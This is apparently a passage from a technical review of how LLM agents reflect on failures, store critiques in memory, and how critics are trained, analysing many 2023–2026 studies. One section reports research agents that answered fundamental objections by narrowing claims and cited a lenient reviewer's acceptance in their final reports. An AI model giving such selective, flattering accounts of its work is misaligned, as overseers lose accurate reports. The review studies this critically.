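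Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, built an agent that lists the datasets used in research papers. Critiques from a language model clearly changed how the agent worked but improved its output only modestly. This result comes from single runs of a small model, and there was no list of correct answers to check the agent's records against.

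### What each critic could read

These studies seem to reach different conclusions about reflection, but their critics also received very different information. The table compares the external information each critic received with what the agent without reflection received.

| Study | Outside information behind the critique | The agent without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Olausson and colleagues, main test | failed tests with expected outputs | wrote new programs from the task alone |
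| Olausson and colleagues, human critics | the same failed tests | received GPT-4's explanation instead |
| Cheng and colleagues | program output and a judge's reasons | wrote a new program from the task alone |
| Tan and colleagues | energies measured in earlier episodes | had no reflections from earlier episodes |
| GAIA test | search results from the current attempt | had the same search results |
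| Huang's pilot | none beyond the attempt itself | solved the same problems without the checklist |

Reflection helped most in DecompGym and the materials search, where the critique carried outside information from earlier attempts into the next one. In the GAIA test and Huang's pilot, the critic had no information that the agent lacked, and reflection made little difference or did harm. This pattern fits the view that much of the benefit comes from information supplied by the environment or an outside judge, and that the critique mainly carries it forward.

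The experiment with human programmers is the clearest evidence against the stronger claim that the wording of a critique does not matter. Both sides started from the same failed test, and better explanations raised the repair rate by 19 points. A critique can therefore add a great deal to a test result, but there is little evidence that a model's own critique does. None of the retry experiments in the table includes the error-message condition that would test this directly.

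The tasks also differ, so the table is inconclusive. GPT-4.1 may have gained little on GAIA because it already responded sensibly to its search results, and the 70B models in Huang's pilot may have been poor critics.

### When an agent does not act on correct criticism

A correct critique may not help if the agent doesn't change course. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports this in agents trying to write research papers. The researchers gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data entering a model for tables have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

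The agents could also get reviews of their drafts from a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, and from three outside reviewing tools. The model reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. At the end, researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

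The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. In the paper on tables, the agent tried six signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. The human expert called this "a huge leap", and the AI reviewer objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish that conclusion. In the paper on personas, both reviewers criticised the agent's hand-picked set of traits.

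The agents responded to specific requests. After a harsh first review, the agent working on personas ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. It later compared its method with a rival under equal conditions, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. But neither agent then looked for a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents usually answered a fundamental objection by narrowing the claim or adding caveats. The agent working on tables rejected all six of its ideas within 14 hours and never tried a seventh, although it had about 110 hours left and finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

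Part of the problem was that the reviews listed the most damaging objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. One of the outside tools was also much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

Rerunning the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software led to similar failures. Whenever the agent stopped early, the software gave it a new review and told it to continue. The agent did find a dataset with real changes instead of the mostly artificial ones used before. However, it used up its model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the most promising one properly.

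Every agent in the study received reviews, so the study cannot show whether the reviews improved the papers. The accuracy of the AI reviewers is also uncertain. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts, although the overlap in specific objections suggests that these reviewers noticed real faults. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The sample was also small, with only two research questions.

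In an essay about the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team reports that its members disagree about whether the agents persisted because they lacked creativity or because they had become locked into their first approach. The instructions may also have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no worthwhile result.

Tan and colleagues also list an agent's failure to follow its own reflections as a recurring problem in their materials search. In DecompGym, however, agents nearly always corrected a fault that the judge had identified. One likely reason is that these faults needed smaller repairs. An agent can change how a program labels its answer without redoing the rest of its work, but if it accepts that a paper's evidence is unsuitable, it has to discard days of work. The research agents could have handed the question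 to a new copy of the model that had not seen the failed approach. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents often used such copies for other jobs but rarely to start again.

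## How stored critiques mislead later attempts

The research agents often failed to act on correct criticism, but agents can also follow wrong criticism for many attempts. The critique in the mug episode blamed the wrong action, but it did little harm because the next attempt succeeded and the loop ended. If that attempt had failed, the critique would have stayed in the agent's memory.

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an error can last. An agent calls an online service several times, gets no reply in time and stores the conclusion that the service has failed, though the cause may be a temporary limit on requests. In later sessions the agent treats this conclusion as fact and avoids the service, so it never gets the reply that would prove it wrong. A Reflexion agent also rereads its older critiques when it writes a new one, which makes them easy to repeat.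 The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory. The narrowed search in the materials study carries a milder form of the same risk.

### Sixteen tasks with repeated critiques

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for this cycle in old logs of Reflexion agents. They measured how often an agent's critiques repeat themselves. If an agent writes n critiques for a task, and c of those after the first are near-copies of an earlier one, the repetition rate is

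c / (n − 1).

A near-copy is a critique whose text scores at least 0.85 for similarity to an earlier one, on a scale where 1 means identical. Suppose an agent writes five critiques, and only the third and fifth are near-copies, the third of the first and the fifth of the second. Two of the four critiques after the first are then near-copies, so the rate is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a task's memory frozen when this rate is 0.5 or higher.

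The ALFWorld logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had up to 15 trials on each of 134 tasks. It wrote at least one critique on 50 of them, and 16 of those 50 had frozen memories. The frozen tasks took 7.6 trials on average, compared with 1.5 for tasks with more varied critiques. Part of this difference comes from how freezing is measured, because an agent that succeeds after one critique has no chance to repeat itself, and longer runs contain more earlier critiques that a new one might resemble.

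By the researchers' count, none of the 121 critiques in the 16 frozen memories named the object that the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine. All 14 of its critiques for that task discussed a tomato and a microwave, although the environment stated the task correctly at the start of every attempt.

### Erasing the memory

To find out whether the critiques caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, erasing the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on its first attempt; in the original logs, they had taken seven and eight trials. It did not solve the other 14 within ten trials. Dixit and colleagues conclude that stored critiques had misled the agent on the two tasks, and that the other 14 were beyond its ability.

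The first conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent has no critiques to read on its first attempt, and erasing its memory makes no difference until the second. The quick successes must come from luck or from some other difference between the old and new runs. In three further sets of runs that kept the critiques, the agent solved one of these tasks on its first attempt every time and the other on its first or second.

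The 14 failures are also hard to interpret. According to the paper's results table, the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks, but the same column lists how many trials each task took, and 12 of the 16 figures are below ten. The figures add up to 121, so the column may count critiques instead. Even then, an agent that wrote only three critiques in a run of up to 15 trials must have stopped because it succeeded.

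On this reading, the original agent solved at least 12 of the tasks within ten trials with its critiques, and the new agent solved two without them. The old and new runs probably differed in something besides memory, so the gap may not mean that the critiques helped. In all four sets of new runs, the agent failed a task that had taken two trials in the original logs.

If the agent's critiques always named the wrong object, its success on so many tasks is also odd. Dixit and colleagues identified the right object from the name of the folder that holds each task's files. If the folders and logs were mismatched, correct critiques would look wrong. A mismatch could also explain why, in another case, the agent seemed to follow a search plan from a different room even though Reflexion's memory does not carry over between tasks. Comparing each critique with the task sentence in its own log would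 show whether the critique named the wrong object.

### Extracting failed actions from the log

Dixit and colleagues then tried a repair in which a program searched the log for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for actions that the agent kept repeating. The program added these to the critique prompt, and the model had to explain each failure before writing a new plan. The table compares this with the other new runs, all limited to ten trials.

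| Condition | Tasks solved, of 16 | Critiques naming the right object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, memory erased | 2 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, critique must quote the failed step | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-3.5, failed actions extracted | 3 | 134 of 156 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary critiques | 2 | 142 of 142 | 0.53 |

The repair raised mentions of the right object from 0 to 86% and cut the average repetition rate from 0.64 to 0.10, but the agent solved only one more task with it than with its memory erased. The rise in mentions is weak evidence of better diagnosis, because the new prompt included the task sentence and an instruction to name the exact objects. The extra task, like the mug episode, was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Once the prompt flagged the failed command, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded. Each task was run only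 once, so the extra success could be luck.

GPT-4o mini named the right object every time, even without the repair, but solved no more tasks than the agent with no memory. Its repetition rate was above 0.5, so a high rate doesn't by itself mean the critiques are false. A new problem was that it wrote critiques as numbered lists of advice, and on one task the agent then entered lines of planning text as commands, which the simulator could not carry out.

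Dixit and colleagues blame pass-or-fail feedback for the repetition. Memories froze on 82% of the WebShop tasks and 32% of the ALFWorld tasks they examined, but on only 17% of the HumanEval problems, where unit tests show which case failed. These domains differ in many ways besides feedback, and ALFWorld returns an observation after every action in addition to a pass-or-fail result. The 46% reported for HotpotQA is instead the share of questions that the agent never answered correctly.

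The repair also helped less on HumanEval than the average suggests. The average repetition rate across four problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two of them on the first attempt and so wrote no critiques for them. The rate rose on the other two. A fairer test would keep the domain fixed and vary only the detail of the feedback.

### Wrong beliefs in newer agents

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful erasure experiment with a recent model in *Is this machine playing?*. They left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. The agents kept notes in text files. One agent wrote, falsely, that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. The researchers later asked this agent to build the tallest tower it could, five times with its full notes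 and five times with every mention of this belief removed. The towers were significantly taller when the belief was removed.

This design changes only the suspect belief in the agent's notes. The tower result was one of 12 comparisons, so it needs repeating, but the other edits also had effects that made sense. Another agent had learned that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. Without that note, it built an average of two towers instead of six. Erasing a whole memory can therefore hide the harm from one false note, because it also removes useful ones.

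A false note can also spread between tasks when agents share a memory. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, built a system that extracts short lessons from an agent's past runs and merges similar ones into guidelines. They tested it on AppWorld, a simulation of nine applications such as email and payments. Many of the applications return long lists one page at a time. One guideline, supported by many runs, was to keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was five. It received five items, concluded that this was the last page and missed the rest.

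The number of runs behind a guideline shows how often the model drew the same lesson, but doesn't prove that the lesson is right. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote one bad guideline by hand so that the agent sets the page limit itself and continues until a page is empty. The agent then completed the task. Its score on hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, a difference of about four tasks, which the researchers would treat as noise. The memory as a whole was useful despite the bad guideline. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of tasks with all the guidelines and 79.8% with none.

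*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested how the content of rules affects performance on 30 AppWorld tasks. The same model completed 23% of the tasks with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect rules on the same subjects. Correct rules clearly did better than incorrect ones, but the difference between incorrect rules and no rules is only about one task.

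### Finding a faulty critique

A developer can first compare each critique with the log, where the task sentence shows whether the critique is about the right goal and the observations show whether the events it describes took place. It is harder to check whether the critique names the right cause. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the payment fails, the agent stores the advice to do the steps in a different order, so its plan still includes the forbidden payment.

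Human annotators found that 22% of the lessons an agent had stored directly from its own runs endorsed an error in this way. Zhu and colleagues propose a system in which two models each attempt a task twice and a third writes lessons from all four logs. A lesson enters memory only if the first two models both approve it. With this system, 5% of the stored lessons endorsed an error. In a separate test, the review rejected 88% of the incorrect lessons but also 18% of the correct ones.

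Even a careful reviewer can't confirm something the agent never observed. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model that writes the memory run read-only queries on the environment before storing a lesson. On questions about a database whose structure changed halfway through the test, the agent passed 39% without memory, 70% with ordinary memory and 73% with the extra checks. The margin of error for ordinary memory was 16 points, so it remains uncertain whether the checks helped.

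The repetition rate is an easy way to choose which critiques to inspect first. It only compares wording, so it misses a false belief that the model rephrases each time and flags sound advice that the agent keeps failing to follow.

The next step is to rerun the task without the suspect critique, starting from the first attempt in which the agent would read it and keeping the model and starting state the same. This comparison needs several runs with the critique and several without, because one run of each is poor evidence about any single task. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated an identical setup, about 32 of 168 tasks switched between success and failure, although the total score barely changed.

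### Storing and removing critiques

A stored critique is easier to correct later if it separates observed facts from inferred causes. In the mug episode, "the lamp is on desk 1" was an observation, while "I should have looked for the lamp first" was the agent's guess. An agent can keep the observation and treat the guess as something to test.

Wang and colleagues tested an agent that stores logs and outcomes, writes fresh advice from them when a new task needs it, and then discards the advice. They compared it with a variant that also stored the advice for later tasks. Discarding the advice worked better in all four settings. With Llama 4 Scout, the agent succeeded on 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks when it discarded its advice and 26.7% when it kept it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap was much smaller, 96.0% against 92.7%.

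Repeatedly rewriting stored lessons can also damage them, even when the original material is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 repeatedly update its lessons from correct solutions to visual puzzles. On 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% with no memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. Keeping the original records lets an agent return to the evidence when a lesson fails.

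Another option is to store several possible causes with a confidence score for each. In the system of Liao and colleagues, new evidence of strength d raises a score p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), up to a limit of 0.99, and evidence for a competing explanation cuts it to 0.25. When the researchers planted false memories in ALFWorld, this system corrected them at nearly twice the rate of a memory that held one conclusion at a time. But the formula treats each piece of evidence as independent. If a model misreads three similar failures the same way, with d = 0.5 each time, a score of 0.7 rises to 0.96 even though the evidence is no better.

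Agents should also stop using critiques that no longer work. *EvoGraph-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that records where each lesson helped and where it failed, and can archive a lesson so that the agent no longer retrieves it. Some lessons become false after the agent writes them. In a game from *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the direction of a control reversed between levels, and all three runs of Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. One run corrected the stored value and failed again when the direction changed back. The other two made the direction a setting to choose at the start of each level, and found the right one within a few actions.

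Deleting a bad critique may not remove its influence. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent's logs still contain the actions it took because of the critique, and a model that reads those logs can draw the same wrong lesson again. They also tested a system that regularly deleted its least successful rules. It did worse than a memory without such deletion in four of six settings, though the two systems also differed in other ways. A developer who removes a false critique should therefore also mark the attempts that followed it, so that the model doesn't treat them as independent evidence.

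## Training a critic on outcomes from the environment

An agent usually discovers that a stored critique is wrong only by acting on it. Developers can do some of this testing in advance by training the critic. They have a model criticise many attempts, run a new attempt after each critique, and adjust the critic's weights to make helpful critiques more likely. They judge whether a critique helped by the outcome of the new attempt in the environment, so nobody has to label the cause of each failure.

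### The objective

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task x and produces an attempt y.
2. The critic reads x and y and writes several different critiques.
3. For each critique c, the agent makes a new attempt y′, and the environment returns an outcome R(y′), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. A learning algorithm makes critiques more likely if their retries beat a baseline b, and less likely if they fell short of it.

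The critic is thus trained to maximise the expected value of R(y′) − b, given the task, the old attempt and the critique.

Suppose retries succeed 30% of the time without a critique and 50% of the time with one. With b = 0.3, the critique's reward is 0.7 if the retry succeeds and −0.3 if it fails. Its average reward is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, which equals the 20 percentage points it adds to the success rate. A useless critique has an average reward of 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, even though 30% of the retries that follow it succeed.

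Subtracting a constant doesn't change which critique has the highest expected reward, but it makes learning less noisy. The baseline makes a bigger difference when compared with a filter that simply keeps every critique followed by a success. If half the critiques are useful and half are useless, with the success rates above, the filter keeps useful critiques equal to 25% of the total and useless ones equal to 15%, so more than a third of the training data would be useless critiques.

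A single retry is also a poor measure of a critique. It takes about 25 retries to reduce the standard error of a critique's success rate to 10 percentage points, half the gap in the example. Training can work with less certainty about each critique because the errors average out over thousands of tasks, but it still needs many retries, which makes code and short puzzles convenient.

Estimating the no-critique success rate for every failed attempt would take more compute. A common alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several critiques of the same attempt and uses their average outcome as the baseline. Each critique's score is its outcome minus this baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes. If two of four retries succeed, the critiques that led to them each score (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the others score −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the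 group provides no training signal.

Because each critique is scored against its group's average, the least harmful critique gets a positive reward even if every critique in the group makes the agent do worse than it would with none. A trained critic therefore still needs a comparison with retries that have no critique. The objective also rewards a better next attempt whether or not the critique's diagnosis is true.

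### Explaining a known failure and detecting an unknown one

An explaining critic is told that an attempt failed and has to work out why, while a detecting critic sees only the attempt and has to decide whether anything is wrong before it gives advice. Both can learn from environment outcomes during training. Only a detecting critic could replace that feedback after training, because an explaining critic still has to be told which attempts failed.

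The two also need different training data. A critic trained only on failures has no examples of attempts it should approve. If developers then used it without a verdict, it might find fault with every attempt, and the agent would keep revising correct answers, as the Rust agent without tests did. A detecting critic must also train on correct attempts and lose reward when its critique leads the agent to make a correct attempt wrong.

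An interactive agent still receives observations when the verdict is withheld. All the agents below receive observations when they act, so their results can show at most the effect of losing the verdict.

### Retroformer

In *Retroformer*, Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023) trained an early critic that gives explanations. They kept the Reflexion loop but replaced its reflection model with the critic, which was based on LongChat, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The actor, GPT-3 or GPT-4, stayed frozen. The training data came from failed attempts at training tasks and consisted of 3,383 critiques for HotpotQA, 523 for ALFWorld and 267 for WebShop.

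Each critique's reward was the score of the attempt after it minus the score of the attempt before it. On HotpotQA the score was F1, so a partly correct answer earned partial credit. On ALFWorld the score was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and since the earlier attempt had failed, the reward was simply the score of the next attempt. A useless critique would still earn the full reward if the next attempt succeeded by luck.

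Yao and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. They set the actor to always choose its most likely output, so that differences between attempts would come mostly from the critique. They also sampled two critiques of each failure and trained a reward model to give a higher score to the one that led to the better retry. They first trained LongChat to imitate critiques with positive rewards, then trained it to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. However, removing randomness from the actor doesn't fully isolate the effect of a critique's content, because any extra text in the prompt can change what the actor does. Retries with an irrelevant critique in the prompt would have been a useful control.

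These are the success rates with GPT-4 as the actor and the larger of two versions of the trained critic:

| | First attempt | Reflexion, 1 retry | Retroformer, 1 retry | Reflexion, 4 retries | Retroformer, 4 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40% | 46% | 51% | 52% | 54% |
| ALFWorld | 77.6% | 81.3% | 97.8% | 85.1% | 100% |
| WebShop | 42% | 42% | 43% | 44% | 46% |

Both methods had the same number of retries and the same verdicts, so extra attempts don't explain the gap between them. The gap was large on ALFWorld, at 22 of 134 tasks after one retry, but the final gaps on the other two benchmarks were only two tasks in 100. The trained critic may have done so well on ALFWorld because it had learned from other rooms which actions the simulator accepts, and that knowledge applies in new rooms too. Retroformer also had the advantage of writing several critiques at test time and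 using the reward model to choose one. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of that choice from the effect of writing better critiques.

The reward is only loosely tied to a correct diagnosis, as one example shows. The agent had to name the *Teen Titans* spinoff series in which a certain actress had done voice work. It found the actress, Tara Strong, but answered with both *Teen Titans* and *Teen Titans Go!*, when only the second was correct. An untrained model's critique mostly repeated the searches the agent had already made. The trained critic usefully drew attention to the spinoff series, but it also incorrectly wrote that the agent had found a video game instead of the series.

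When the HotpotQA critic is used, its prompt states that the agent was unsuccessful. All the Retroformer scores above depend on such verdicts, so they give no evidence that the critic could detect failures on its own.

### CTRL: criticising programs without running them

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL, a method for training a critic to detect errors in code. CTRL trains the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to critique programs written by a frozen copy of the same model, using 18,820 competition problems with tests. Each critique must analyse the program, suggest improvements and end with a verdict of correct or incorrect. When in use, the critic cannot run the program, and the cycle of critique and revision stops when the critic judges the program correct.

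Training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote critiques using hints based on test results. The hint for a program that passed was to approve it briefly, and the hint for one that failed completely was to suggest starting again. For a program that failed some tests, the hint contained the exact error and test case. The researchers then trained the model to write the same critiques from prompts without the hints. In the second stage, they used GRPO and rewarded each critique if the revised program passed all the tests. Some of the training programs were already correct, so a critique that led the generator to break one received no reward.

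The next table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns are percentages of all programs.

| Feedback used for the revision | Test results at use | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, first program | no | 7.88% | – | – |
| raw test results | yes | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| untrained critique of the test results | yes | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0% |
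| untrained critique | no | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| CTRL after the first stage | no | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL after both stages | no | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| CTRL after both stages, three rounds | no | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

Without test results, the trained critic matched an untrained one that had them. This is good evidence that training can make up for missing test results when the task is to judge a program. Test results might also have helped the trained critic, but the table doesn't include that condition.

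The rows with test results also provide the error-message control that the retry experiments on programming lacked. The critique of the results scored 2.8 points higher than the raw results, so interpreting them did help. But nearly half of that lead came from leaving correct programs alone, which an ordinary loop would also do by stopping when the tests pass. The remaining 1.5 points or so came from better repairs.

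Extra attempts alone cannot explain the gain from CTRL. Without a verdict on correctness, there is no way to tell which of two programs is better, so replacing the first with a new one would leave the expected score at 7.88%. But a critic that identifies wrong programs could raise the score even if its advice were useless, because the generator would retry mostly where it had failed.

The accuracy of the critic's verdicts suggests that this effect could be large. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Training raised CTRL's score from 88 to 93 on one class of programs and from 34 to 45 on the other. They assign the higher score to programs that passed, but the labels are probably swapped. If about 8% of the programs were correct, an F1 of 93 on correct programs would allow only about a dozen mistakes per thousand programs, and the F1 on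 incorrect programs would be near 99, not 45.

With the labels reversed, the scores imply that the critic rejected about 37% of the correct programs and accepted about 10% of the wrong ones. If each rejected program were replaced by a new one, the revision formula predicts a gain of about 3.8 points, almost the same as the measured 3.9. This prediction is too high because new programs succeed less often on problems that the model has just failed. The formula also predicts the loss of many more correct programs than were lost in practice. Even so, the critic's verdicts may account for much of the gain. A control that kept the verdicts but deleted the critic's advice would show how much.

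The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a generator it had not trained with. Over several rounds, it raised GPT-4o's success rate on CodeContests by up to 23.5% in relative terms, compared with up to 106.1% for the generator it had trained with.

### Separate critics for agents

*The Lighthouse of Language* (2025) applies the same division of labour to interactive agents in a method called critique-guided improvement. One model proposes actions, and a separate critic gives it precise verbal guidance, on the grounds that a numerical score alone conveys too little. Using a separate critic does not by itself show whether the critic can detect failures or only explain them.

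In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) trained separate models for reflection and for predicting success. Their ALFWorld agent has a reflection model that receives the outcome of each episode and writes advice for the next one. A small success predictor estimates the chance that a proposed plan of action will succeed. At every step, the agent generates five possible plans and takes the first action of the one with the highest estimate.

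The reflection model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected reflections. A reflection was preferred if it followed a failure and preceded a success, and rejected if it followed a success and preceded a failure. This left out reflections between two failures, which are the natural comparison for the preferred ones. The preferred and rejected reflections also followed different outcomes, so the training signal partly reflects whether the earlier episode went well.

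The success predictor was trained on segments of four actions and observations, each labelled with the outcome of the whole episode. After training on 140 tasks, it was correct on about 60% of the segments from new tasks. After training on five more episodes from each new task, with their outcomes, it was correct on about 85%. By a rough count from the agent's success rates and episode lengths, neither accuracy was better than always predicting success, which would have been correct on about 77% of the segments before the extra episodes and 85% after them, because the agent usually succeeded.

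A better measure is the chance that the predictor ranks a segment from a successful episode above one from a failed episode. This rose from 66% to 93%; guessing would give 50%. The predictor learned to tell good segments from bad ones, but to do this well on an unfamiliar task, it needed feedback from the environment on that task.

With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the extra episodes, MUSE solved 90% of the new tasks, compared with 51% for Reflexion. This gap doesn't show the effect of the critics alone, because MUSE also trained its actor on successful episodes and considered five continuations at each step.

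### Rewarding reflection inside the acting model

Developers can also train the acting model itself to reflect, rather than training a separate critic. The lessons can then affect its behaviour even without a critique in the prompt. Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reflect, Retry, Reward* with open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When a model failed a task, it wrote a reflection and tried again. If the second try succeeded, GRPO rewarded only the words of the reflection, not the answer. They wanted to teach the model to reflect well in general rather than to do one task.

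The experiments used two tasks. In one, the model had to choose a software tool and fill in its parameters, and a checker compared the result with a stored correct answer. In the other, Countdown, the model had to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, and a program could check its answer from the question alone. For efficiency, training used only questions the model had failed.

This table gives four of the ten results. The share of failures repaired is calculated from the other two figures.

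| | First try | After reflection | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, tools, before training | 66.4% | 69.4% | 9% |
| the same, after training | 72.2% | 77.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools, before training | 64.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| the same, after training | 68.7% | 74.9% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown, before training | 6.0% | 10.2% | 4% |
| the same, after training | 34.9% | 45.0% | 16% |
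| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown, before training | 31.7% | 38.0% | 9% |
| the same, after training | 41.6% | 50.3% | 15% |

The share of repaired failures rose in all four cases, but this doesn't prove that the reflections improved. The trained models were also better at the tasks, so blind retries would have succeeded more often, and the study didn't include them as a control. After training, the small Qwen model solved 34.9% of the Countdown problems on its first try. If blind retries on the failed problems succeeded at even half that rate, they would repair more of them than the reflections did.

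The improvement on the first try is the more surprising result. It needs no verdict when the model is used, because the model hasn't reflected on anything yet. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflection improves reasoning in general. But their error analysis suggests that much of the small Qwen model's progress on Countdown came from learning to use only the numbers in the question. Before training, 73.7% of its answers broke this rule, and afterwards 34.3% did.

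The second try still depends on a checker to detect when the first one has failed. The model's training set contained no correct answers, so it could not learn when to leave an answer unchanged.

### Agent-Reflex

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, trained an agent to recover from problems within a single attempt. They built 557 simulated environments modelled on widely used tool services, such as hotel booking and spreadsheets, each with 60 tasks that a program could check. To learn how tools fail, they collected 24,510 error messages from runs on nine benchmarks and sorted them into eight families, including timeouts, missing permissions and unavailable servers. They then inserted such errors into 20% of the tool responses in their environments.

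Nine language models attempted the tasks. An analyser compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 short recovery rules. One rule for the hotel service is to treat creating a payment link as the start of a booking, not as a completed payment.

The agent, based on Qwen3-8B, learned from these rules in three ways. In some examples, the program restored the environment to its state just before the first mistake, showed the agent the relevant rule and let it continue. In others, the agent restarted the task with the rule. In the rest, a simulated user turned the rule into a correction during the conversation. The researchers kept only successful attempts and deleted the rules from the prompts before training. The final set of 54,000 attempts also included ordinary successes.

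A last stage of reinforcement learning rewarded task success, with a quarter of the attempts in noisy environments. It added a second signal based on the rules. For each word w of an action taken in situation h, the program computed

Δ = log P(w | h, rule) − log P(w | h).

If the rule raises the probability of a word from 10% to 40%, Δ is log 4, or about 1.4. The training then reinforced the words the agent had chosen, giving more weight to those with a higher Δ. The agent can thus learn which parts of a long attempt fit the advice, whereas a single reward for success weights every part equally.

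Averaged over five benchmarks of tool use, Agent-Reflex scored 58.6, compared with 40.2 for the original model and 44.7 for the same model with Reflexion. Agent-Reflex needs no written critique or second attempt when it is used, so extra attempts don't explain its gain, but the extra training might. On one noisy benchmark, the full version scored 45.9 and versions with one component removed scored between 41.3 and 44.5, all far above the original model's 20.2. To isolate the effect of reflection, the researchers would have to replace the recovery examples with an equal number of ordinary successes.

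The noisy benchmark is also the closest these studies come to removing the environment's feedback. On one set of customer service tasks, Agent-Reflex's score fell by 38%, from 62.1 to 38.4, when tool responses were misleading or incomplete. The original model's score fell by 46%, from 26.2 to 14.1. The noisy runs also used a stricter scoring rule, which may account for part of both drops. Agent-Reflex was somewhat more robust to noise, but most of its lead under noise was already present without it, and it still depended heavily on accurate responses.

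### Training on explanations without a reward

This kind of gain may not require outcome rewards. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, had a coding agent attempt a task and then write an explanation of the attempt, covering an important decision, the evidence for or against it and any correction. They trained the agent to predict the words of its explanations, using its actions only as context. No reward measured whether an explanation had helped, and later attempts did not include the explanations.

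The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, and the main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to be fixed by editing a project's code. The agent solved 44.2% of them before training and 49.2% after 20 rounds of training on explanations. Training the same model with GRPO on task success took 40 rounds and 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%, while training on explanations reached 49.0% in 1.3 hours. The one-point difference is too small to matter, but the time saved is large. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the paper gives the trained agent's score as 26.8% in one place and 29.0% in another, up from 23.9% before training.

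Light and colleagues also withheld the final verdict while the agent wrote its explanations, and the score was again 49.2%. They suggest the agent could learn enough from the tests it had run during the attempt. The explanations therefore did not need the final verdict, but training still used the environment. The agent received the output of its own commands, and the researchers had used test results to select the 767 training problems, keeping those the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

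They also trained the agent on single problems that it had failed in all 64 initial attempts. Its success rate reached 1.75% on one and 3.29% on another, and they present this as learning from failures alone. But 64 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%, so the agent may already have been able to solve these problems occasionally. Its success rate on a third problem, which it had initially solved in 2 of 64 attempts, rose to about 12%, which is better evidence of learning.

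The agent makes one attempt and reads no critique, so its gain cannot come from retries or from a verdict received during use. It is less clear whether the explanations have to be correct. Doubling the weight of the words that stated corrections raised the score on 64 training problems from 50.6% to 54.4% after one update, which suggests that the content of the explanations matters. A stronger test would pair each attempt with an explanation of a different attempt and train the agent on those pairs. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from practice at writing about code rather than from lessons about particular failures.

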